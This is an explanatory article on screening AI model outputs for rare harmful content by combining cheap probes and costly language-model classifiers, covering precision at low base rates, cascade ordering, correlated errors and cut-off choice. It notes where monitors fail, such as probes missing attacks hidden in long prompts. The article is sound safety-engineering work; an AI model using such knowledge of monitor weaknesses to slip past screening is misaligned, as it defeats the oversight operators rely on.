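# Combining cheap and precise classifiers, in series or in parallel, to screen for rare harmful outputs

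## The task and its measures

Output screening is the automatic checking of exchanges between people and an AI model for content that could help someone do serious harm. A program called a classifier scores each exchange and flags it if the score passes a set level. Companies that run large language models (AI systems that generate text, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT) screen for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, among other things. Harmful exchanges make up a tiny fraction of the traffic. An operator can look for them with a cheap classifier, a costly and more precise one, or both. The main question is when a cheap first stage that passes suspect exchanges to a costly second stage does better than a single classifier or two running in parallel.

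### Why services screen, and what a flag sets off

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a determined attacker can get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a set of jailbreak attempts on a Claude model with and without classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

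Systems respond to flags in different ways. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score is too high. Anthropic's current products often respond more mildly. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every user request, and a cybersecurity flag sends the request to a less capable model, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. OpenAI combines real-time classifiers with human review, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A flag can also trigger only a second check by a stronger classifier, as in the system Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They point out that a first stage can flag much more traffic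 if it escalates instead of refusing.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the flag blocks the answer or only triggers further analysis. If it blocks the answer, a legitimate user goes without help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. A newer classifier for the same model flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI similarly warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If the flag only triggers further analysis, a false alarm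 uses some computing and perhaps causes a short delay.

### What it costs to check everything

Running the best available classifier on every exchange is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that monitoring every interaction with a second language model could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. Smaller classifiers cost less, but those of Sharma and colleagues still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues then tried a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, which resisted attacks better but cost about 50% more than the earlier pair. For Astra, OpenAI monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost". Because harmful exchanges are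 rare, nearly all of this money is spent on harmless ones.

Two kinds of classifier matter here. A language model classifier is itself a language model. The operator either prompts a general model with instructions and the exchange and takes its verdict, or fine-tunes a model (continues its training on labelled examples) until it gives a harmfulness score. Either way a second model has to process the whole exchange from scratch. A probe avoids this. As the screened model processes text, its layers produce activations, long lists of numbers that later layers work on, and a probe is a small classifier that computes a score from those numbers. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, the score at a given token is

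σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights learnt from labelled examples, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this last step. Cunningham and colleagues work out the saving for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. One pass through the 4-billion-parameter version, a small separate classifier by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

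### The measures, on a million exchanges

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all screened items that are truly harmful, is 0.01%. The service has two hypothetical classifiers. Classifier A is cheap, at 1 unit of cost per item, and classifier B is precise, at 100 units. (The ratio is only a stand-in. A probe can be far cheaper than that relative to a language model, while the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built had a first stage about a third as expensive as its second.)

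Sensitivity, which machine learning calls recall, is the share of harmful items that the screen flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, so it equals 1 minus specificity. These three measures don't depend on how common harmful items are, but precision does. Precision, which medicine calls the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The flag rate is the share of all items that the screen flags.

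| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Harmful items caught | 95 | 90 |
| Harmful items missed | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 50,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 8.3% |
| Flag rate | 5.0% | 0.11% |
| Total cost | 1 million | 100 million |

A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of item produces more than 500 false alarms for every catch. Even B, which wrongly flags only one harmless item in a thousand, is wrong in eleven flags out of twelve. The reason is visible in the formula for precision:

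precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

When the base rate is far below the false positive rate, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. B's false positive rate of 0.1% is ten times the base rate, so its precision would stay near 9% even if it caught every harmful item. For half of its flags to be correct, B would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

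Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision in use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used balanced test sets, as many researchers do, with half of the items in each class. On such a set, classifier A would have a precision of 95%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over to real use better, but only if the test items resemble the real ones. Kramár and colleagues found, for example, that a simple linear probe missed about 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

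Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is misleading at this base rate. A screen that never flags anything scores higher than B because it makes 100 errors per million items, while B makes about 1,010.

The Youden index (J), which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a common single-number summary in medicine, but it fails here in a less obvious way. A scores 0.900 and B 0.899, so the two look equivalent. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, but in the example one point of sensitivity is a single harmful exchange and one point of specificity is about 10,000 harmless ones. Using A instead of B catches five more harmful exchanges but raises about 49,000 more false alarms, or some 9,800 per extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio, which is the number of false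 alarms the operator would accept to avoid one miss. Decision theory provides a way to choose a cut-off from that ratio.

The cut-off, or threshold, is the score above which a classifier flags an item. Lowering it catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves, so the figures for A and B are each one point on such a curve. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. This area can make a screen for rare harm look better than it is, because most of it lies at false positive rates too high for practical use. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average area above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 43% of the high-stakes cases,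 against 55% for the best language model. In the running example, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give low false positive rates more weight by computing the area between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, which moves the screen along its existing curve so that it catches fewer harmful outputs, or by training a classifier with a better curve. Anthropic at least partly took the second approach when it revised the Fable 5 biology classifier in August 2026. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content and retrained the classifier, and biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. A higher cut-off could have produced the same fall, so the 85% figure alone doesn't show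 whether sensitivity changed. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content.

Companies publish flag rates more readily than any other measure, and when harmful traffic is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. For classifier B, the flag rate is 0.11% and the false positive rate is 0.10%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system would have refused 0.05% of production queries, and almost all of those refusals would presumably have been false alarms. Sensitivity is much harder to measure on live traffic, because someone has to find the harmful items that the screen missed.

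### Rule and schedule

Combining A and B requires choosing a rule and a schedule. The rule determines the final verdict from the individual results, and the schedule determines which items each classifier runs on. These are separate decisions, though the terms "serial" and "parallel" tend to obscure the difference.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules commonly used in medicine to combine two tests. Under the AND rule ("believe the negative"), the screen flags an item only if both classifiers flag it. Under the OR rule ("believe the positive"), one flag is enough. The AND rule generally reduces false alarms but misses more harmful items, and the OR rule does the reverse. The size of these effects depends on how often the two classifiers err on the same items. The band rule ("believe the extreme") gives the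 first classifier two cut-offs. The screen passes items that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain items in between to the second classifier. Kramár and colleagues use this rule with a probe as the first classifier and a prompted language model as the second. Some systems combine scores instead of verdicts. In the final design of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the verdict on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted average of the probe's score and the second classifier's.

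The operator can run both classifiers on every item, or run one first and use its result to decide whether to run the other. The second arrangement is a cascade, and its escalation rate is the share of all items that the first classifier sends to the second.

Epidemiologists usually mean the AND rule when they write of serial testing and the OR rule when they write of parallel testing. Usage varies, however. Fanshawe and colleagues use the two words for the schedule: testing is serial if earlier results decide whether later tests take place, and parallel if every participant gets every test. Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists, keeps the two decisions apart and gives formulas for both rules under both schedules. The formulas look different on the page but are algebraically the same. For the AND rule, for instance, the parallel version of specificity is

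spec(A) + spec(B) − spec(A) × spec(B)

and the serial version is

spec(A) + (1 − spec(A)) × spec(B)

which multiplies out to the same thing. The schedule leaves the error rates alone, provided that B would return the same result on an item whether or not A had run before it.

The schedule changes the resources required. Running A and B on all million exchanges uses 101 million units under any rule. Under the AND rule, an item that A passes can't be flagged, so the operator can run B only on A's 50,000 or so flags. This lowers the total to about 6 million units, with identical verdicts. Running B first would raise it back to about 100 million. Under the OR rule, B can skip the items A flags but must still check the other 950,000, for a total of about 96 million. A cascade with the OR rule therefore saves almost nothing when harm is rare. It may also be slower than running the classifiers in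 parallel, since any item that needs both has to wait for them in turn. In an AND cascade, only the escalated items wait, about one in twenty here.

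## Probability theory of AND and OR screens

When harm is rare, the precision of a screen depends far more on its false positive rate than on its sensitivity. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gave an example with software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A small installation writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. A detector that catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, precision falls to 58%. If it catches them all but wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%.

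Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He also doubted that people would tolerate many false alarms. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm when half of its signals are false, though he knew of no such experiments with security staff.

A false positive rate near one in 100,000 is hard to achieve with a single classifier. Two classifiers can get close to it under the AND rule, which multiplies their false positive rates.

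### The formulas for both rules

The sensitivity of the AND rule is A's sensitivity times the probability that B flags a harmful item that A has flagged. Estimating that probability requires joint data on the two classifiers, and such data are often missing. Manufacturers of medical tests, for instance, usually report on each test separately, as Böttcher and Felder (2025) note in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*.

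The usual way around the problem is to assume conditional independence. Among harmful items, B is assumed to flag the same share whether or not A has flagged them, and the same goes for harmless items. (Over the traffic as a whole the two results still go together, because harmful items tend to set off both classifiers.) The second factor is then simply B's sensitivity, and the AND rule gives

sensitivity = sens(A) × sens(B)

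false positive rate = fpr(A) × fpr(B)

where sens and fpr stand for the sensitivity and false positive rate of each classifier. Under the OR rule, an item escapes only if both classifiers leave it unflagged. The same reasoning gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sens(A)) × (1 − sens(B))

specificity = spec(A) × spec(B)

Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, uses these formulas under the same assumption. The formulas give the following results for the running example.

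| | B alone | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 90 | 85.5 | 99.5 |
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | 50 | 50,945 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 63% | 0.2% |
| Total cost, stopping early where possible | 100 million | 6.0 million | 96 million |

The AND rule lowers the false positive rate to one in 20,000 and raises precision from 8.3% to 63%, but loses 4.5 catches. The OR rule misses almost no harmful outputs, but it keeps all of A's false alarms and adds most of B's. Compared with the AND rule, it gains 14 catches and raises about 50,900 more false alarms, or about 3,600 for each extra catch. The Youden index still ranks the OR rule highest of all the options, at 0.94, and the AND rule lowest, at 0.85.

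Two bounds hold even without the independence assumption. An AND screen flags only items that both classifiers flag, so it cannot catch more harm than the less sensitive classifier does alone. An OR screen flags every item that either classifier flags, so it cannot raise fewer false alarms than the less specific one. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that such bounds also hold with three or more tests.

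### Expected cost and the order of the stages

The expected cost per item of a cascade that starts with A is

cost(A) + escalation rate × cost(B)

Under the AND rule, the escalation rate is the share of items that A flags:

base rate × sens(A) + (1 − base rate) × fpr(A)

For the running example, this comes to 0.0095% + 4.9995%, or about 5.01%. If each run of B takes 100 units, the cascade takes an average of 1 + 5.01 = 6.01 units per item. Harmful items account for less than 0.01 of those units. So when harm is rare, how often B runs depends almost entirely on A's false positive rate.

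Under the OR rule, the 95% of items that A leaves unflagged are escalated to B, so early stopping saves little. Making A more specific reduces the saving further, because B then has more items to check. Böttcher and colleagues compare how many tests each rule requires at different prevalences (prevalence is the medical term for the base rate). For a first test with the same sensitivity and specificity as A, early stopping saves more under the AND rule whenever the prevalence is below 50%. By their formulas, at a prevalence of 0.01% the AND rule needs an average of 1.05 tests per item and the OR rule needs 1.95, compared with two without early stopping.

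Swapping the two classifiers changes only the cost, because the products in the accuracy formulas are the same in either order. Under the AND rule, it is cheaper to start with A if

cost(A) + flag(A) × cost(B) < cost(B) + flag(B) × cost(A)

where flag(A) and flag(B) are the shares of all items that A and B flag. Rearranging gives

cost(A) / (1 − flag(A)) < cost(B) / (1 − flag(B))

The operator should start with the classifier that has the lower cost divided by its probability of a negative result. This ratio is the cost per item cleared. It is about 1.05 for A and 100.1 for B, so A goes first. Because harm is rare and both classifiers clear most items, both probabilities are close to 1, so cost nearly always decides the order. B would go first only if it cost less than about 1.05 units. When two tests cost the same, the one that flags fewer items goes first. Böttcher and Felder give an example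 with two blood markers for prostate cancer.

Under the OR rule, a positive result ends the testing, so the operator instead divides each classifier's cost by its probability of a positive result. That gives about 20 for A and 92,000 for B, so A goes first again.

Both ordering rules extend to any number of independent tests, according to Ünlüyurt's (2025) review *Sequential testing problem*. With dependent tests, finding the order with the lowest expected cost is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but one method's expected cost is never more than four times the minimum. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) looks for exact solutions that also cover dependent tests and combination rules other than AND and OR, and proves that this general problem is even harder. These difficulties don't affect a pair of classifiers,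 because the cost then depends only on how often the first one flags, and the inequality above holds whether or not the two are independent.

### A sensitive or a specific first stage

Suppose the operator raises A's cut-off, so that its sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and its specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The AND cascade then catches 72 harmful items instead of 85.5, raises 10 false alarms instead of 50, and uses 2.0 million units instead of 6.0 million. The higher cut-off stops about 40,000 harmless items and 15 harmful ones from reaching B, which would have caught 13.5 of the harmful ones. For each additional harmful item missed, the operator saves about 296,000 units, enough for nearly 3,000 runs of B, and avoids three false alarms.

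Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on the budget. With only 2 million units, an operator could run the strict cascade on all traffic and catch 72 harmful items. The same budget would cover the original cascade on a random third of the traffic, catching about 29, or B alone on 2% of the traffic, catching about two. A cheap, highly specific first stage is worthwhile when the second stage is so expensive that the operator can run it on only about 1% of items.

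With 6 million units available, the operator must decide whether one more catch justifies using 296,000 units. An operator who had seriously considered running B on everything should find that number small, because moving from the original cascade to B alone uses 94 million more units for 4.5 more catches, or about 21 million each.

Textbooks on screening tend to recommend a sensitive first test. Fanshawe and colleagues cite an epidemiology textbook for the view that high sensitivity is often desirable in the early phases, and they explain that a patient missed by the first test never gets the second. With the strict version of A, the cascade can catch at most 80 in a hundred, even if B is perfect. Böttcher and Felder, by contrast, favour putting the more specific test first under the AND rule, because it triggers fewer second tests.

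The two recommendations are compatible. Böttcher and Felder take both tests and their cut-offs as given. The pair then has the same sensitivity in either order, so starting with the test that clears more people doesn't lower it. The textbook advice is about which test or cut-off to choose, and that choice does change the pair's sensitivity. B rechecks the items A flags and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it doesn't check the items A missed. A's specificity therefore mainly determines the cost, while its sensitivity determines how much harm gets through. An operator can set A's cut-off as low as the budget for B allows.

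### When two stages beat one

Compared with running B on everything, the AND cascade saves computing and avoids false alarms, but it loses the harmful items that B would have flagged and A did not. The cascade is better if

computing saved + false alarms avoided × cost of a false alarm > catches lost × cost of a miss

with everything in the same units. Per item screened, the three quantities are

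computing saved = (1 − escalation rate) × cost(B) − cost(A)

false alarms avoided = (1 − base rate) × fpr(B) × (1 − fpr(A))

catches lost = base rate × sens(B) × (1 − sens(A))

In the running example, the cascade saves 94 million units and avoids 950 false alarms for 4.5 lost catches.

The first line shows that a cascade saves compute only when the share of items A clears is larger than the ratio of A's compute per item to B's. Here A clears 95% of items and uses 1% as much compute as B, so it easily meets this condition. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, as in the first cascade of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, it has to clear more than a third of the traffic before the cascade saves any.

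If computing were free, the best choice would depend only on how many false alarms the operator would accept to avoid one miss. Compared with B alone, the AND rule avoids about 211 false alarms for each catch it loses, so it is best if the operator would accept fewer than 211. The OR rule catches 9.5 more harmful items than B alone but raises about 49,900 more false alarms, or roughly 5,300 per extra catch, so it is best if the operator would accept more than that. B alone is best between those two thresholds. A alone is never best, because the OR rule beats it whenever the operator would accept enough false alarms for A to beat the AND rule.

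These ranges show how much the case for the cascade depends on the number of units each run of B uses. If an operator counts one miss as 1,000 false alarms, B is clearly better on errors alone, since the 4.5 catches the cascade loses count as much as 4,500 false alarms and it avoids only 950. But the cascade also saves 94 million units, so it is still the better choice overall if the operator would use less than about 26,500 units, or 265 runs of B, to avoid one false alarm. That seems likely if a false alarm only triggers another automatic check, and less so if it denies a legitimate user an answer.

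A similar comparison shows when B is worth adding to A. As a second stage, B uses 5 million units to remove about 49,900 of A's false alarms, or roughly 100 units each, but it also drops 9.5 of the harmful outputs that A caught. Adding B is probably worthwhile if the operator blocks flagged answers, but it may not be if the operator only stores flagged exchanges and rarely looks at them.

### When the classifiers err on the same items

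The figure of 50 false alarms for the AND cascade depends on the assumption of conditional independence. Böttcher and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for two antibody tests that target different proteins of the same virus, but they warn that it can fail when people interpret images repeatedly. The assumption could also fail for text classifiers. A student's question about how a pathogen spreads is harmless but resembles a dangerous request, so it may well set off both a probe and a language model.

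Covariance terms correct the formulas. Among harmful items, the probability that both classifiers flag is

sens(A) × sens(B) + cov(harmful)

and among harmless items it is

fpr(A) × fpr(B) + cov(harmless)

Each covariance is zero under independence and positive if the classifiers tend to flag the same items. The first expression is the AND rule's sensitivity and the second is its false positive rate, so positive covariance helps the rule on harmful items and hurts it on harmless ones. The OR rule's sensitivity instead falls by cov(harmful) and its specificity rises by cov(harmless), because the classifiers together flag fewer distinct items when their flags overlap.

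Fanshawe and colleagues explain that the sensitivity and specificity of the individual tests limit the values the covariances can take. For example, the harmless items that both classifiers flag can't outnumber those flagged by the one with fewer false positives. The limits for A and B are as follows.

| | Under independence | Under any possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AND: harmful items caught | 85.5 | 85 to 90 |
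| AND: false alarms | 50 | 0 to about 1,000 |
| OR: harmful items caught | 99.5 | 95 to 100 |
| OR: false alarms | 50,945 | about 50,000 to 51,000 |

The AND rule's false alarm rate is by far the most uncertain of the four. If A also flags every harmless item that B flags, the combined false positive rate is 0.001, the same as B's alone, rather than 0.00005. The cascade then raises about 1,000 false alarms instead of 50. If the classifiers are still independent on harmful items, precision falls to 7.9%, slightly below the 8.3% that B achieves alone. Fanshawe and colleagues note that the AND rule usually raises precision, but that strong correlations that differ between the two classes can undo this.

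The correlation coefficient can make the problem look small. For A and B, the highest possible correlation among harmless items is only about 0.14, because A flags fifty times as many of them as B does. At that value, A also flags every harmless item that B flags. A correlation of 0.01, which most people would dismiss, more than doubles the false alarms, from 50 to about 119, and reduces precision from 63% to 42%. A correlation of 0.1 produces about 740 false alarms. B's false positive rate on the harmless items that A escalates is more informative, since it rises from 0.1% under independence to 2% under complete overlap.

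Complete overlap also changes the break-even condition, since the cascade no longer avoids any false alarms. But the saving in computing doesn't change, because it depends only on how often A flags. If the overlap is complete among harmful items as well, the cascade returns the same verdicts as B, with 90 catches and about 1,000 false alarms, but uses only 6% as much computing. Dependence between the classifiers is therefore a much smaller risk for an operator who adopts a cascade mainly to save computing than for one who counts on it to remove false alarms.

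Real results can depart far from independence. Fanshawe and colleagues give an example in which patients with bowel symptoms took the same stool test for hidden blood twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. They calculated that, if the tests were independent, the OR rule would raise the sensitivity to 0.990 and lower the specificity to 0.811. The observed specificity was 0.864, and the sensitivity stayed at 0.900 because the second test found no cancer that the first had missed. The data included only ten cancers, so the sensitivity is very uncertain.

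The figures for healthy patients are more reliable and more relevant to the AND rule. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the results had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Repeating one test is an extreme case, and two classifiers of different kinds should overlap less, though how much less has to be measured. Where no joint data exist, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend recalculating the results over the whole range of possible covariances.

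### Multiplying rates over many stages

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the best-known classifier cascade, a face detector. It examines small square sections of an image, called sub-windows, at every position and at many sizes. The test set had 507 faces and 75,081,800 sub-windows, or about one face per 148,000 sub-windows, so faces were rarer there than harmful exchanges are in the running example.

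In the later journal version of the paper, Viola and Jones report that a single classifier built from 200 features (simple comparisons of brightness between neighbouring rectangles) found 95% of faces with a false positive rate of one in 14,084. They say a practical detector needs a rate closer to one in a million. Adding features would have improved accuracy but slowed the check of every sub-window.

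Their solution was an AND cascade with many stages, in which each stage examines only what the previous ones have let through. The overall detection rate is the product of the stages' detection rates, and the overall false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates. With ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces and 30% of the other sub-windows, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and 0.30¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the rest. Each stage can therefore have a false positive rate of 30%, which would make a single classifier useless. Each stage's detection rate must be very high, however, because at 95% instead of 99%, ten stages would keep only about 60% of the faces.

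This is why the early stages have such low cut-offs. Viola and Jones lowered the cut-off of a two-feature classifier until it passed every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the sub-windows without a face. Slides by Viola (2001) show a cascade with a similar start, in which a one-feature stage passes about 50% of the non-faces, a five-feature stage cuts this to 20%, and a twenty-feature stage cuts it to 2%.

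The two-stage formula for expected computation extends to more stages, with each stage adding its own computation times the share of sub-windows that pass all the earlier ones. Because faces are rare, that share is nearly equal to the combined false positive rate of the earlier stages. The final detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features but evaluated only about 10 features per sub-window on average. At one setting, it found 91.4% of the faces in the test set with 50 false detections, so about nine in ten of its detections were correct.

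Viola and Jones did not have to assume independence, because their formulas use each stage's rates on the examples that reach it. Those examples are harder than average, so at a given detection rate the later stages have higher false positive rates than the early ones. B would likewise have a higher false positive rate on A's escalations if their false positives overlapped. Viola and Jones counter this by training each new stage on the non-faces that all the earlier stages wrongly let through, so it specialises in their mistakes. An operator could likewise train B on harmless exchanges that A escalates.

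The errors of separately trained detectors overlapped more. Viola and Jones trained two more detectors in a similar way and took a majority vote of the three. At 10 false detections, the vote raised the detection rate from 76.1% to 81.1%, but at 167 it made no real difference. They called the gain modest and said this was because the detectors' errors were correlated.

They also compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The single classifier trained on all the examples that the ten stages had used, including the hard ones that the cascade had collected. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast.

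## Decision theory of cut-offs

A and B have had fixed error rates so far, but the operator can change those rates by moving each classifier's cut-off. The difficulty is deciding how many more false alarms to accept in order to catch more harmful outputs.

### The best cut-off for one classifier

Write p for the base rate and R for the miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost per exchange is

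p × R × (1 − sens) + (1 − p) × fpr

Suppose the operator lowers the cut-off slightly, so that the false positive rate rises by a small amount d. The extra false alarms cost (1 − p) × d. Sensitivity rises by d times the slope of the ROC curve at that point, which saves p × R × slope × d. The curve of a reasonable classifier flattens as the cut-off falls, so each further step saves less than the last. The expected cost is lowest where the saving just equals the cost:

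slope = (1 − p) / (p × R)

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett reach the same result by drawing lines of equal cost on the ROC graph. The best cut-off is where the ROC curve has the same slope as these lines. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones five to one, so the slope is 5 if both errors cost the same and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the slope is 9,999 / R, where R is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

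The slope of the ROC curve at a cut-off is also the likelihood ratio of that score, or how many times more common it is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. An exchange at the best cut-off therefore has a probability of 1 / (1 + R) of being harmful. An operator who would accept 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A classifier trained on balanced data won't output such probabilities directly, so it is usually easier to work from the ROC curve.

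Suppose, for example, that B's scores are normally distributed (in a bell curve) among harmless exchanges and among harmful ones, with the same spread but with averages 3 standard deviations apart. This B is weaker than the one in the running example. Its best cut-offs on a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, are as follows.

| Cost ratio R | Best slope | Cut-off, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Harmful items caught | False alarms |
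|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 21 | 72 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.04 | 49 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 1.50 | 93 | 66,800 |

### The cost ratio implied by the Youden index

The last row of the table is the cut-off that maximises the Youden index. Since J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, it peaks where one more point of either brings exactly one point of the other, so where the slope is 1. Setting (1 − p) / (p × R) equal to 1 gives

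R = (1 − p) / p

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator who maximises J implicitly treats one miss as equal to 9,999 false alarms. The operator therefore flags every exchange that is more likely to be harmful than the average exchange.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this argument for medical tests. Smits shows that J treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally undesirable only when half of the population is ill, although Youden's original paper described this as a property of the index. At a prevalence of 25%, J gives one missed patient the same weight as three false alarms, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. Smits finds it hard to imagine a cancer specialist valuing a missed lung tumour differently in men and women merely because it is more common in men. Böttcher and Felder reach the same condition by modelling the value of a test's information.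 In their model, J measures that value when the prevalence equals the treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

In the running example, J is 0.944 for the OR rule and 0.855 for the AND rule. That ranking is right for an operator who would accept 9,999 false alarms to avoid one miss, and OR stays the best choice until that number falls to about 5,300. Smits argues that such a high ratio is reasonable when a health system screens for a rare disease and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor, because a false alarm then does little harm compared with a miss. An AI company might be in a similar position if a flag only stores the exchange for later searches. If a flag blocks an answer, such a ratio means that one miss is as bad as blocking several thousand users. That is a much stronger claim, though an operator might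 defend it for answers that help with a biological weapon.

The index is easy to repair by weighting the false positive rate:

weighted J = sens − (1 − p) / (p × R) × fpr

A screen that flags nothing scores 0, and a higher score always means a lower expected cost. The running example gives these values.

| | R = 9,999 (ordinary J) | R = 1,000 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0.944 | 0.486 | −4.10 |
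| A alone | 0.900 | 0.450 | −4.05 |
| B alone | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.800 |
| A AND B | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.850 |

At a ratio of 100, the OR rule and A alone are worse than no screen. The AND rule's results change little across the columns because it raises so few false alarms.

The true ratio may be unknown, but the operator only has to place it within a wide range, because B alone is best for any ratio from about 211 to 5,300. Smits argues that a rough sense of which error matters more is enough. That is a little optimistic here, since R = 100 and R = 1,000 both treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm but favour different rules.

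Two other common rules have the same weakness as J. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* lists them among the best-known ways to choose a medical cut-off. The closest-to-corner rule picks the point on the ROC curve nearest to perfect classification, where sensitivity is 1 and the false positive rate is 0. It minimises (1 − sens)² + fpr², and setting the derivative to zero gives

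slope = fpr / (1 − sens)

The product rule maximises sensitivity times specificity, which gives a slope of sens / spec. Neither formula contains the base rate or the cost of an error. For normal scores with equal spread, J and the corner rule choose the same cut-off by symmetry, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* reports similar estimates from the two in that case. The corner and product rules also rank the four options of the running example as J does, with OR first and AND last. An operator learns little about which screen to use from finding that all three rules agree.

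Another approach is to set a limit on the false positive rate and maximise sensitivity within it, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. It suits an operator who can tolerate blocking, say, one harmless exchange in a thousand, and who wants a limit that is easy to monitor from the flag rate. But the limit also implies a cost ratio. For the normal-score B, a limit of 0.1% puts the cut-off at 3.09, where the slope is 118, so R is 9,999 / 118, or about 85. If harmful traffic became ten times as common and the operator kept the same limit, the implied ratio would fall to about 8.5. The operator should therefore raise the limit when attacks increase, unless misses have become less serious.

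### Choosing two cut-offs together

With two classifiers, the best cut-off for each depends on the other's. Suppose an operator uses the AND rule and has to keep the overall false positive rate at a fixed level. If the classifiers are conditionally independent, the overall sensitivity is the product of their sensitivities, and the overall false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates.

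The operator can raise fpr(A) by 1% of its value and lower fpr(B) by 1% of its value, which leaves their product practically unchanged. The first change raises sens(A) by some percentage, and the second lowers sens(B) by some percentage. Because the overall sensitivity is a product, it rises if A's percentage gain is larger than B's percentage loss. In that case the operator should keep going, and in the opposite case the operator should reverse the trade. No trade helps once the two percentages are equal:

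slope(A) × fpr(A) / sens(A) = slope(B) × fpr(B) / sens(B)

Each side is the percentage by which that classifier's sensitivity changes when its false positive rate changes by 1%.

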